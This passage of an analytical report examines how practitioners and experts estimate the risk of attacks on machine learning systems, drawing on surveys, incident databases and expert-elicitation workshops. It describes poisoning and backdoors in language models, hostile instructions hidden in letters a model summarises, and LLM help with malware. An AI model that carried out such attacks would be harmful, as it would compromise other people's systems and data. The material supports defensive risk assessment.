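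The other practitioner worked in banking, where clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data. He thought the security team would stop any attack before it reached his department. But a client with permission to query a model could extract information about its training data without having to get past the security team. Mink and colleagues did not attack either system, so the two cases don't show how likely a successful attack was, but they do show that practitioners can be wrong when they are confident that nobody can reach their system.

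In a third case, a data scientist who summarised contracts said of a client's data, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train". He did not know whether anyone had checked it for tampering. Several participants treated such data as internal and therefore safe. Teams often worked separately, so the people training a model could not say how others had collected the data, and the collectors did not know how the model would use it.

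Short descriptions of attacks did not reliably clear up these misunderstandings. When Mink and colleagues defined AML and gave examples near the end of the interview, several participants misunderstood what an attacker would need or which defences would work until they had discussed it in detail. Respondents to the survey of 139 practitioners received two sentences about each attack and had no chance to discuss them, so some probably rated attacks they had misunderstood.

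Other studies also suggest that many practitioners, including some who worry about attacks, lack the knowledge or tools to judge their exposure. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners in 2021 and found low awareness of both ordinary security and attacks on machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues note that this survey found no link between awareness and general education, which agrees with the later survey's result on degrees. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations in 2020. Poisoning was the organisations' largest concern, but according to Mink and colleagues, most lacked tools to protect their models and wanted guidance.

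Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, claim that people with security experience, security education or privacy education tend to be more concerned. Their survey had only 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning, a much broader question than whether an attack threatens the respondent's own system.

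Kakkad and colleagues' statistics do not support the claim. They used Fisher's exact test, whose p-value is the total probability of the observed table and every possible table that is no more likely. But they calculated the probability of the observed table alone, which makes the p-value too small. They also made arithmetic errors in two of the three results. For privacy education, their formula gives about 0.18, but they reported 0.001. The correct p-values from their published tables are about 0.80 for security experience, 0.07 for security education and 0.73 for privacy education, so none of the three links is significant.

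The closest result is for security education, and it also points in an unexpected direction. One of the seven people with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one. With 12 people, this difference could easily be chance.

The eight respondents who had worked with neural networks also said which types they thought might have security problems. Four named convolutional networks, a standard type for recognising images, which seven of the eight had used. Four named generative adversarial networks, which only one of them had used. Kakkad and colleagues suggest that these models' complexity or known weaknesses may explain the answers. The word "adversarial" may also have influenced some respondents, as it seems to have influenced some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed.

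### How many systems can outsiders reach?

Low concern may be reasonable if most practitioners who say outsiders have "no access" are right. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what people outside their company could see, change or query. About 72% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 7% said the data were public. About 76% kept the model itself closed. Query access was more common, with 40% allowing it and 48% not.

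A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to data, queries, model or outputs. A third allowed outsiders to send queries and see the results, which model stealing and membership inference usually require. These figures make "no access" a more plausible reason for dismissing poisoning than for dismissing attacks that work through queries.

Researchers often assume more access than attackers have. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by one overview, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three it altered more. In the survey, about 30% of practitioners took no training data from public sources, and roughly 11% took between 10% and 30% of their data from them. Many published attacks that copy or fool a model also need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5% of practitioners set a limit in this range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than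 100, or an unlimited number.

So a practitioner may be right to dismiss an attack that a researcher has demonstrated. But Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks they studied are possible in practice. A system that answers unlimited queries is open to an attack that needs 500, and an attacker who controls 30% of the training data can carry out an attack that needs only 1%. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed that the share required can be tiny for language models.

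Even if attackers cannot access the finished training dataset, they may be able to access its sources. Of the practitioners who kept their training data closed, 47% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could tamper with public data before the company collects it. 48% of all respondents also took models from other organisations and trained them further on their own data. Such a model could already contain a backdoor when the company receives it.

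Like the ratings, these answers depend on what practitioners know. The engineer who thought evasion required access to internal systems would probably still have reported correctly that his model had an API. Someone who did not know where a colleague got the data could not have answered correctly. Grosse and colleagues note that the survey covers only the routes practitioners know about, so real exposure may be greater.

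In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to respondents' systems. This is weak evidence against the explanation that people with AML courses report more concern because they work on more exposed systems. The researchers tested 56 relationships and set a strict threshold, so they would have missed a weak link. They also did not measure whether anyone had a motive to attack.

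### Ignorance or local knowledge?

A good explanation of an attack should raise practitioners' concern if they were unconcerned out of ignorance, but change little if they were unconcerned because they knew their system. Interviews by Bieringer and colleagues provide a rough test. Five of the 15 participants did not mention adversarial machine learning until asked about it, and another third were not very concerned. When the interviewers raised the subject, six participants said they felt insecure about it, including three who had not mentioned it before and two who had given it low priority. For at least these five, low concern did not reflect a settled judgement about their systems.

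Feeling insecure is different from concluding that an attack is likely. A participant who wants to read more about membership inference may find that it poses no threat. The interviewers may also have implied through their questions that there was something to worry about. The other participants could have stayed calm because they knew their systems, or because they still misunderstood the attacks.

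Some low ratings fit neither explanation. When Mink and colleagues asked about defences, one participant answered "It's not my problem, actually" and said the job belonged to a security programmer. Such a person could think an attack quite likely and still call it irrelevant to their own work. The survey question was about that relevance, so this answer would have counted as low concern.

On this evidence, both explanations are true of some practitioners, and which is more common probably depends on the attack. Practitioners are often right to worry little about poisoning by outsiders, since most companies don't give outsiders access to the training data. A claim that nobody can carry out evasion, model stealing or membership inference deserves more suspicion, because many models accept queries from outsiders and practitioners sometimes don't realise that queries are enough for these attacks.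 The claim that nobody would want to attack is the hardest to check, because practitioners can understand a system well without knowing who might want to harm it.

### A model trained on in-house clinical data

One respondent to the survey of 139 practitioners called poisoning irrelevant because interference was very unlikely with training data "from clinical studies we conduct ourselves". As an example of what this reason covers, a company might train a model on 10,000 patient records from its own studies to decide who needs a follow-up scan. All probabilities below are invented.

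An outsider would have to break in and alter records without anyone noticing. To match the 10% to 30% in most published experiments, this person would need to change 1,000 to 3,000 of them. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that someone tries and a 5% chance that the attempt works:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01% a year

The respondent's reasoning seems sound here. But someone also has to label the records by marking which patients needed a scan. Another respondent in the same survey reported that a partner's employees, who feared that automation would replace them, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Suppose ten people each label 1,000 records. Each of them then controls 10% of the data without breaking into anything. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of deliberately giving wrong labels, the chance that at least one does so is:

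1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 0.049, or 4.9%

If the company's checks miss one case in five, the risk from labellers is 0.049 × 0.2, or about 1% a year, 100 times the risk from outsiders. If a successful attack would cost 2 million euros, the expected loss is about 20,000 euros a year from labellers and 200 euros from outsiders. Having a second person label every record might reduce the share of missed cases to one in 100, and the risk from labellers to about 0.05% a year.

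The company may also have started from a downloaded model. In that case it did not train the model only on its own data, and someone could have planted a backdoor in it before the company's studies began.

To estimate the risk, the company needs to know who labels the records and where its model came from. Someone who runs the studies can answer these questions but may not think to ask them. A colleague who has studied AML is more likely to ask about labels and downloaded models, and a security specialist may be quicker to suspect an employee. If they all conclude that every record has two independent labels and that the company trained its model from scratch, "irrelevant" is a reasonable answer, and the specialists have no reason to rate the risk higher than the person who runs the studies does.

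The same company might use a language model to summarise letters from patients' doctors. Nobody outside can reach its training data or query it directly, so the usual reasons for low concern still seem to apply. But anyone who can send a letter can attempt prompt injection by hiding instructions in the text. To notice this, the staff would have to ask whose writing the model reads. Neither the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues nor the two surveys covered prompt injection. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT from their survey of 271 practitioners, so the results mostly describe people who work directly with models or training data. Many developers of language model applications never train a model.

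## Can estimates of attack risk be checked against what has happened?

Estimates of attack risk can be checked against past events only to a small extent. Surveys of practitioners have mostly collected ratings such as "high" or "low" instead of the probabilities needed to test calibration, and nobody knows what share of attacks on AI systems is recorded.

### What the 139 practitioners had seen

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had already experienced "a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems". Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said yes. Seven reported one circumvention, six reported two, one reported three, two reported four, and eight reported more than four. Together they reported at least 70 circumventions, including at least 40 from the eight people in the last group.

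The questionnaire asked for a description of the most severe case only, so at least 46 of the 70 have no description at all. The 24 people gave these answers:

| What the respondent described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Five of 139 respondents (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. The respondents were not a random sample of practitioners, but if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 8.1%.

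Classifying the answers adds about as much uncertainty. Respondents doubted that anyone had deliberately caused two of the five cases, the errors in autonomous vehicles. Without those two, the share falls to 2.2%. If all nine unclear answers were counted as attacks on machine learning, it would rise to 10.1%.

Respondents also described some attacks elsewhere in the questionnaire. In a comment about membership inference, one respondent described users who tried out different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then told others how to get past them. This is evasion rather than membership inference. Grosse and colleagues add that they may have underestimated how often attacks occur because 35 respondents were academics without industry experience.

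### Two figures near 17%

17.2% of respondents rated their risk over the next 12 months as high or very high. This share can't be validly compared with either the 17.3% who had seen a circumvention, which would suggest that practitioners are well calibrated, or the 3.6%, which would suggest that they worry too much.

The figures cover different periods and events. The question about the past had no time limit, so a respondent with ten years of experience was reporting on all ten. Some answers described criminals using company computers to mine cryptocurrency rather than someone fooling a model.

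Both shares come to 24 people, but the 24 worried respondents are not necessarily the 24 whose systems had been attacked. A summary table in the paper lists the link between past circumventions and the 12-month rating as not significant, without giving the numbers.

The ratings also have no fixed numerical value. Suppose "high" and "very high" mean an 80% chance of attack, and every other answer means 5%. The respondents would then expect about 25 attacks between them:

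24 × 0.80 + 115 × 0.05 = 24.95

Suppose instead that "high" and "very high" mean 20%, which is a lot for a serious event, and every other answer means 1%:

24 × 0.20 + 115 × 0.01 = 5.95

The first interpretation fits the 24 people who had seen a circumvention, and the second fits the five who described an attack on machine learning. The same respondents can look well calibrated, far too worried or far too relaxed, depending on which interpretation and count someone chooses.

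The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not go back to the same people a year later to ask whether their systems had been attacked. Even a follow-up would have covered too few systems to test the estimates precisely. If five of 139 systems (3.6%) were attacked in a year, that result would be compatible with an estimated risk of 2% for every system and also with an estimate of 6%. To measure a rate of 3.6% to within one percentage point, researchers would have to follow about 1,300 systems for a year.

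### Attacks that leave no trace

A larger survey would still miss the attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose attackers succeed against 100 of 1,000 systems, and the owners notice half of these attacks and report a fifth of those. The record then contains ten attacks, a rate of 1%, so a correct estimate of 10% would seem ten times too high.

The gap is probably widest for membership inference and model stealing, because both can consist of ordinary-looking queries that leave the model working as before. A company may learn that someone copied its model only when a suspiciously similar product appears. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people, none of whom monitored their models for attacks.

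Missed attacks make it especially hard to compare people with different knowledge, because knowledge also helps people notice attacks. Suppose trained and untrained engineers both have 10% of their systems attacked, but the trained engineers notice 60% of the attacks and the untrained engineers notice 10%. The trained engineers will record attacks on 6% of their systems, and the untrained engineers on 1%. If each group estimates the risk from its own records, both estimates will look perfectly calibrated against those records, but both will be too low.

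The survey allows a crude comparison of concern with past events. Respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning were more concerned than the others but reported about as many past circumventions (an average of 0.52, compared with 0.49). However, most of the circumventions that people described were not attacks on machine learning.

People from IT security firms reported 1.0 on average, compared with 0.44 for everyone else. The appendix lists these figures under healthcare, but the group size beside them matches the 15 people from IT security, so the labels seem to have been swapped. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and may be due to chance. If it is real, security firms may attract more attackers, or their staff may notice more attacks.

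Precautions can also make an accurate estimate look wrong. Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who estimated a higher 12-month risk worked for organisations with more protective measures (p = 0.013). If a bank expects attacks on its fraud filter, strengthens the filter and then sees few attacks that year, its estimate may have been right for the old filter. An assessor therefore has to specify whether the estimate assumes current or planned safeguards.

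### What people list and what gets recorded

Other researchers have looked for a point of comparison outside surveys, in public databases of AI incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers write about, the risks researchers write about, and the harms recorded in news reports.

The data on developers came from 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card describes a model and its limits. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned 37,401 risks, including duplicates.

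The 967 risks identified by researchers came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects them from 43 published frameworks. The harms came from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. The table shows the share of each source that falls into the relevant categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
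| Privacy and security, total | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| – attacks on AI systems and security flaws in them | at most 3% | 6% | 1% |
| – leaks of private information | at most 3% | 6% | 7% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use, by which they mean attacks that use AI, such as deepfake videos used to swindle immigrants in Canada. Attacks on AI systems, however, make up about six times as large a share of researchers' lists as of recorded incidents. Developers pay little attention to these attacks, since privacy and security together account for only 3% of their mentions.

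One percent of 869 incidents is about nine, few enough for classification errors to matter. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the researchers' risks, it chose the same category as human coders 83% of the time. It also had to put each incident into a single category. If a thief fools a face recognition system to steal money, the case is both an evasion attack and a fraud, and classifying it as fraud removes it from the count of attacks on AI.

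A share of mentions can show what a group writes about but not how likely the group thinks a risk is, because a framework lists a risk once whether its authors give it a 50% or a 0.1% chance. Copying further distorts the developers' shares, since a paragraph pasted into 1,000 model cards counts 1,000 times.

The share of recorded incidents that are attacks also can't be treated as a probability, because it depends on how many other incidents the database records. Suppose the database added ten attacks on AI systems in each of two years, while its total intake grew from 200 incidents to 1,000. The share of attacks would fall from 5% to 1%, although their number stayed the same. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many systems were exposed, which the database does not record. Because the database relies on news coverage, it may also miss attacks such as the manipulation of a fraud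 filter inside a bank.

The difference between 6% and 1% could mean that researchers overestimate attacks on AI, or that the attacks are common but badly recorded. The comparison does not fully separate two kinds of expertise, because many developers are also researchers, as Rao and colleagues point out.

### Does a short record mean a small risk?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models, which are models that attackers cannot easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

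Their argument compares the errors that a robust model prevents with the errors it adds. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Out of 10,000 inputs, 9,900 are honest and 100 are attacks:

Ordinary model: 9,900 × 0.05 + 100 = 595 errors

Assume that the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If it is 94.05% accurate, it makes the same number of errors:

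Robust model: 10,000 × 0.0595 = 595 errors

So if making the model robust lowers its accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points, the company is better off with the ordinary model, even before paying for the extra training. In general, the break-even drop in accuracy is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks.

This result depends on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Raff and colleagues note that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake, because a fraudster moves the money abroad while an honest customer might return it. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth using at any accuracy above about 86.3%. A robust model could then be worth using even though it makes far more mistakes on honest customers.

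The answer also depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues have no measurements of this share and assign likelihoods using their own judgement. They put the likelihood of poisoning near zero, and they rate evasion "low" or "medium" unless the attacker would need complete knowledge of the model. An argument that companies can do without robust models therefore depends on expert estimates that themselves need checking.

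They support these estimates with eight case studies, mostly from a public collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. By their account, three were academic demonstrations, and three were weaknesses in real products or services that outsiders found and disclosed. One was Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results. Only one was a clear crime, in which fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

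The paper's selection rules shortened the list by excluding attacks that people had carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon posted racist messages. This was poisoning in the ordinary sense, since users corrupted what Tay learned. Excluding such cases makes sense for a paper about automated attacks, but an insurer would have to pay for the damage whether the attack was automated or manual.

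A small number of recorded attacks is good evidence that few took place only if most attacks become public. Suppose that attackers poison 200 companies' models in a year, and that each case has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With only 20 attacks, it would be about 82%. A year with no public cases is therefore about six times as likely if there were 20 attacks as if there were 200. That is some evidence for the lower number, but it would not outweigh a good reason to believe the higher one. If each case had a 10% chance of becoming public, a year with no public cases would practically rule out 200 attacks.

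Someone who infers a low risk from the lack of recorded attacks is assuming that attacks usually become public. A security specialist may know how often companies keep ordinary breaches quiet, but attacks on models could be harder to notice and so become public less often.

One argument against robust models is that attackers often have an easier route and defenders often have a cheaper safeguard. This argument does not depend on records of past attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest, for example, that the tax office could have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys. The argument is weaker for poisoning. They reason that attackers who must change a lot of data would do better to spend their effort elsewhere, but 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model.

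Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because these have more determined attackers or more people depending on them. For an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart, they conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable defences. They also expect that as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. If they are right, a low attack rate in past records would be a poor guide to future attacks, even if the records were complete.

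### Looking at incidents before making an estimate

Incident records have grown since then. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses two sets of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The first has 346 incidents for the 18 months to October 2024, or about 19 a month. The second has 1,688 newly documented incidents for the 20 months to June 2026, or about 84 a month.

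The published counts combine attacks on AI systems with other matters, such as insurers using AI to refuse claims, so the increase in the total does not mean that the risk of attack has quadrupled. More products, more reporting, or a change in how the researchers gathered cases would also raise the total.

RiskLens is a program that takes a description of an AI product and finds past incidents that might be relevant to it. For each incident, it shows a summary, sources, an invented scenario for the user's product, and ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency that the user can change. Tang and colleagues tested it with 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, so the results may not apply to people who assess risks at work.

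Participants first chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. After exploring the incidents, they could revise the diagram. They then rated their own plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness, rigour and confidence. One participant described their first judgement as "just like a gut feeling" and said the sources made the decision easier to defend.

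None of this shows that the revised assessments were more accurate. The study had no control group, so an hour of thinking about the product without seeing any incidents might have had the same effect. No independent expert rated the plans. Tang and colleagues do not report whether participants raised or lowered their likelihood ratings, and nobody compared those ratings with later events. The rise in confidence could even be harmful if accuracy did not rise with it.

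A list of incidents also leaves out the products that had none. Someone assessing a customer service chatbot might see five cases in which similar chatbots leaked data. That is a rate of 5% if 100 such chatbots exist, but 0.005% if 100,000 exist. The cases are equally vivid either way, so a reader who sees only them may give the same estimate.

Incidents can still improve an assessment by revealing an attack route the assessor had overlooked, or by giving a reason to dismiss one. A participant in the study noticed that an incident about data use without consent would not apply to a company that had already obtained consent. This kind of reasoning helps assessors judge whether an attack could work on a particular system, even when the records cannot show how often anyone tries it.

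### What could be measured now

Assessors can test whether an attack would work before criminals attempt one. A company can ask its machine learning and security staff to estimate the probability that a hired tester will get a harmful input past a model within a week. It can then run the test on many models and score the estimates against the results. One respondent to the survey of 139 practitioners had already seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system with the owner's permission.

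Attempts are harder to count, but Raff and colleagues recommend estimating their number by checking a random sample of the model's inputs by hand. If a company checks 1,000 inputs and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of the total. Suppose its ordinary model is 95% accurate and a robust one would be 94.5% accurate. The two would be equally accurate overall if about 0.53% of inputs were attacks, so on these figures the company should keep the ordinary model, provided that a successful attack does no more harm than any other error.

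The checkers would again need knowledge to recognise an attack. A random sample would also probably miss an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Such checks could give assessors a usable record within weeks for a spam filter that faces thousands of attempts a day. They would reveal almost nothing about a backdoor that someone might plant once in ten years, so the company would still have to rely on expert judgement there.

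## Do AI specialists and security specialists give different estimates?

When attacks are rare, a company has little choice but to ask experts how likely they are. AI specialists and security specialists know different things about the same attack, so their estimates might differ. The three expert panels below did not compare the two groups, but they do show how far informed people can disagree about a probability, and what they disagree about. Two of the panels covered attacks carried out with AI, and the third covered attacks on AI systems as one of 24 risks.

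### Two readings of the same benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how much a language model would help criminals with malware. In their scenario, a criminal group has entered the systems of a large US company through a phishing email and must now develop and deploy malware there. The researchers told the experts that such a group succeeds 25% of the time without a language model, a figure that came from professional forecasters in another study.

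The experts then estimated the chance of success with models of increasing ability. The researchers described ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. For each of five puzzles, the researchers asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle their model could solve.

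Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The researchers dropped two of these seven because they had misunderstood the question, leaving five complete sets of answers, plus partial answers from the two people who left early. The experts discussed the puzzles in two groups. The table shows each group's average final estimate, calculated from the published individual answers.

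| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Time of fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that developing real malware means handling many connected problems at once, unlike solving an isolated puzzle. They added that few people know how to get good work out of a language model.

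Murray and colleagues give a combined figure of 40–65% for a model that has mastered the benchmark. None of the workshop's five final answers for Frog WAF falls in that range. Three people said 70% or more and two said 38%.

### Did background cause the split?

The researchers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and made sure that each group had people from the public and private sectors. They had invited everyone for their knowledge of both cybersecurity and AI, and the published answers don't include what each person trained in. The groups therefore don't separate AI specialists from security specialists, and readers can't tell from the paper whether the groups happened to differ in background.

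The experts' written reasons don't divide clearly by specialism either. One expert in the cautious Group B admitted they couldn't solve Just Another Pickle Jail within four hours, but still gave only 35% for a reason about AI, that "building LLM tools is still hard". The highest final estimate, 75% for Frog WAF, came from someone in Group A whose security experience pushed the estimate up. They had watched capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid web application firewalls, which filter malicious requests to a website.

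Some experts also seem to have given higher estimates because they did not know a subject well. One called the pickle puzzle very impressive without understanding every stage of it. Another worried about overrating Frog WAF because they were weak in Java, the language the puzzle uses. If this is common, someone who knows a technique well might be less alarmed by a model that can perform it. Two remarks are only weak evidence, but they suggest the opposite pattern to the survey of 139 practitioners, where people who had taken courses in adversarial machine learning (AML) gave higher ratings.

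The discussions are a more likely cause of the split than the experts' training. Only the first answers to the first puzzle came before any discussion. At that point, Group A's estimates ranged from 27% to 35%, while Group B's were 25%, 25.5% and 75%. The expert who had said 75% lowered the estimate to 30% after talking to the others. From then on, each group had heard its own members' arguments but not the other group's.

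On the pickle puzzle, one member of Group A began at 40%, heard the others defend 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points during that round. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that they had taken from the discussion the idea of asking whether a puzzle resembled a real network and worrying less about its difficulty. If all the experts had discussed the puzzles together, they might have settled on either group's view, and the result would have looked like agreement.

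With only five people, a statistical test can't reliably show that the two groups differ. There are ten ways to divide five people into a group of three and a group of two. If group membership were unrelated to the answers, everyone in one group would still answer higher than everyone in the other in two cases out of ten. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.2, which the answers to the two hardest puzzles already give. The calculation also assumes that the answers were independent, which they weren't after the first discussion.

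The percentages don't measure the risk of attacks on AI systems, since the attacker here uses the model against an ordinary company. They are also dated, because the most capable model that the researchers used for comparison was OpenAI's o1 from 2024. But AI and security specialists would probably disagree about attacks on AI systems too. To estimate the risk of a backdoor, for example, they have to start from a laboratory result (250 poisoned documents were enough) and judge whether a criminal could get such documents into a particular company's training data. There is some reason to expect their estimates to differ, because AI specialists know more about the experiment and security specialists know more about the criminal.

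### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, a procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. It is a variant of the Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The workshop completed the whole procedure in 15 minutes per puzzle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version, in which experts work on their estimates over several weeks.

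In the first step, "investigate", each expert reads the evidence and answers alone. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. For example, an expert might say that a step in an attack has a 40% chance of success, that 30% to 60% is plausible, and that they are 80% confident in this range. Letting experts choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it is meant to reduce overconfidence.

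In the second step, "discuss", the experts look at one another's numbers and reasons to share evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree. In the workshop, for example, some experts had assumed that the model could solve a puzzle every time, and others that it could do so once. In the later version, "can solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, lead the discussion and question the experts' reasons.

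The third step, "estimate", is a second private round in which experts can change their answers. In the fourth, "aggregate", the researchers combine the answers mathematically. They turn each expert's answers into probability distributions. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part of the risk from that expert's distributions, and repeats this many times. All experts count equally, although researchers could instead give more weight to those with a better record on questions with known answers.

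For quantities such as the number of attacks, the mean of the distribution is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are its lowest and highest possible values and m is the best guess. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attacks a year, and the expert is certain that the number lies between 10 and 90:

(10 + 4 × 20 + 90) / 6 = 30

The mean is 50% above the best guess because the expert gave so much probability to high values. Two people with the same best guess can therefore have quite different mean estimates of risk. If security specialists gave more probability to very bad years than AI specialists do, a survey that asked only for best guesses would not show the difference.

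### Experts disagreed most about quantities

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts went through the full protocol for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each person made 50 estimates, covering ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability, and gave a range and a reason for each estimate.

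The expected annual damage is the number of criminal groups, times the number of attacks each attempts, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage a successful attack does. The experts disagreed far more about the three quantities (groups, attempts and damage) than about the chance of success at each step. Their estimates of the quantities also spread further apart for more capable AI, but their estimates of the probabilities did not.

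Part of this may come from the scale. An expert who starts from a success rate of 60% can't go above 100%, but 100 criminal groups could become 1,000. The disagreement still matters, because errors in the quantities multiply. Suppose two experts both put the chance of success at 10%, and one of them doubles the other's figure for each quantity:

100 groups × 10 attempts × 0.1 × $200,000 = $20 million

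200 groups × 20 attempts × 0.1 × $400,000 = $160 million

They agree completely about how well the attack works, and one expects eight times as much damage as the other.

People who track criminals might know how many criminal groups there are and how often they attack. Machine learning engineers have no particular reason to know this, and neither do security engineers who fix software. If AI and security specialists do give different estimates, the difference seems more likely to appear in these quantities than in the technical steps. This is a guess, because the published findings on disagreement don't separate the nine experts by background. The same quantities matter for attacks on AI systems, where even less is known about how many people are attempting them.

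One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, the researchers' figure for attackers without useful AI. Taken literally, this means that AI would make the attackers worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert overlooked the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was wrong and replaced it. Asking experts whether they accepted the baseline would have helped distinguish these explanations. The question would be especially useful with a mixed panel, since security specialists have more grounds for disputing a baseline than AI specialists do.

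Another expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability on one part of the attack. This could be carelessness, or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that part.

### Agreeing with the group is not calibration

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the stated ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. This correlation is 1 if the ranges always get wider as the distance grows and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

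It would be easy to take the expert with 0.8 for the best calibrated of the nine. But the score involves no real outcomes. Suppose an expert answers three questions as follows:

| Group's average | Expert's best guess | Expert's range | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 20–25% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 30–50% | 70% |
| 25% | 55% | 30–80% | 65% |

The ranges widen as the expert disagrees more with the group, so the score is a perfect 1. But two of the three ranges do not contain the true answer, and the expert did best on the question where they disagreed most with the group.

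The score can also penalise experts for knowing more than their colleagues. It assumes that everyone has the same information, so a person who disagrees with eight colleagues should become less sure. Murray and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value. The assumption is false for a panel of different specialists. For example, eight security generalists and one person who has spent years poisoning models could be asked to estimate the chance that a poisoning attack works. The specialist may be right to disagree and to be confident, but the score would make this person look overconfident.

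The same team, Murray and colleagues, came closer to testing an expert against a right answer when they checked their baseline figures. They sent a security expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but less so if he also disputed many of the genuine figures. A reviewer who objected to six of the 12 at random would catch all three false ones about 9% of the time. The genuine figures were also the team's own estimates, so the test shows that he could spot a number out of line with the rest of the field's evidence, but not that he could have produced an accurate one himself.

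*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as an unsolved problem. Knowing a subject is a different skill from estimating probabilities about it, and security specialists may be no better than AI specialists at making such estimates.

### What 272 experts rated and what worried them

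A much larger panel did cover attacks on AI systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of 24 kinds of AI risk, participants rated the severity of only those they said they had expertise in. They did this by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. All participants also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list.

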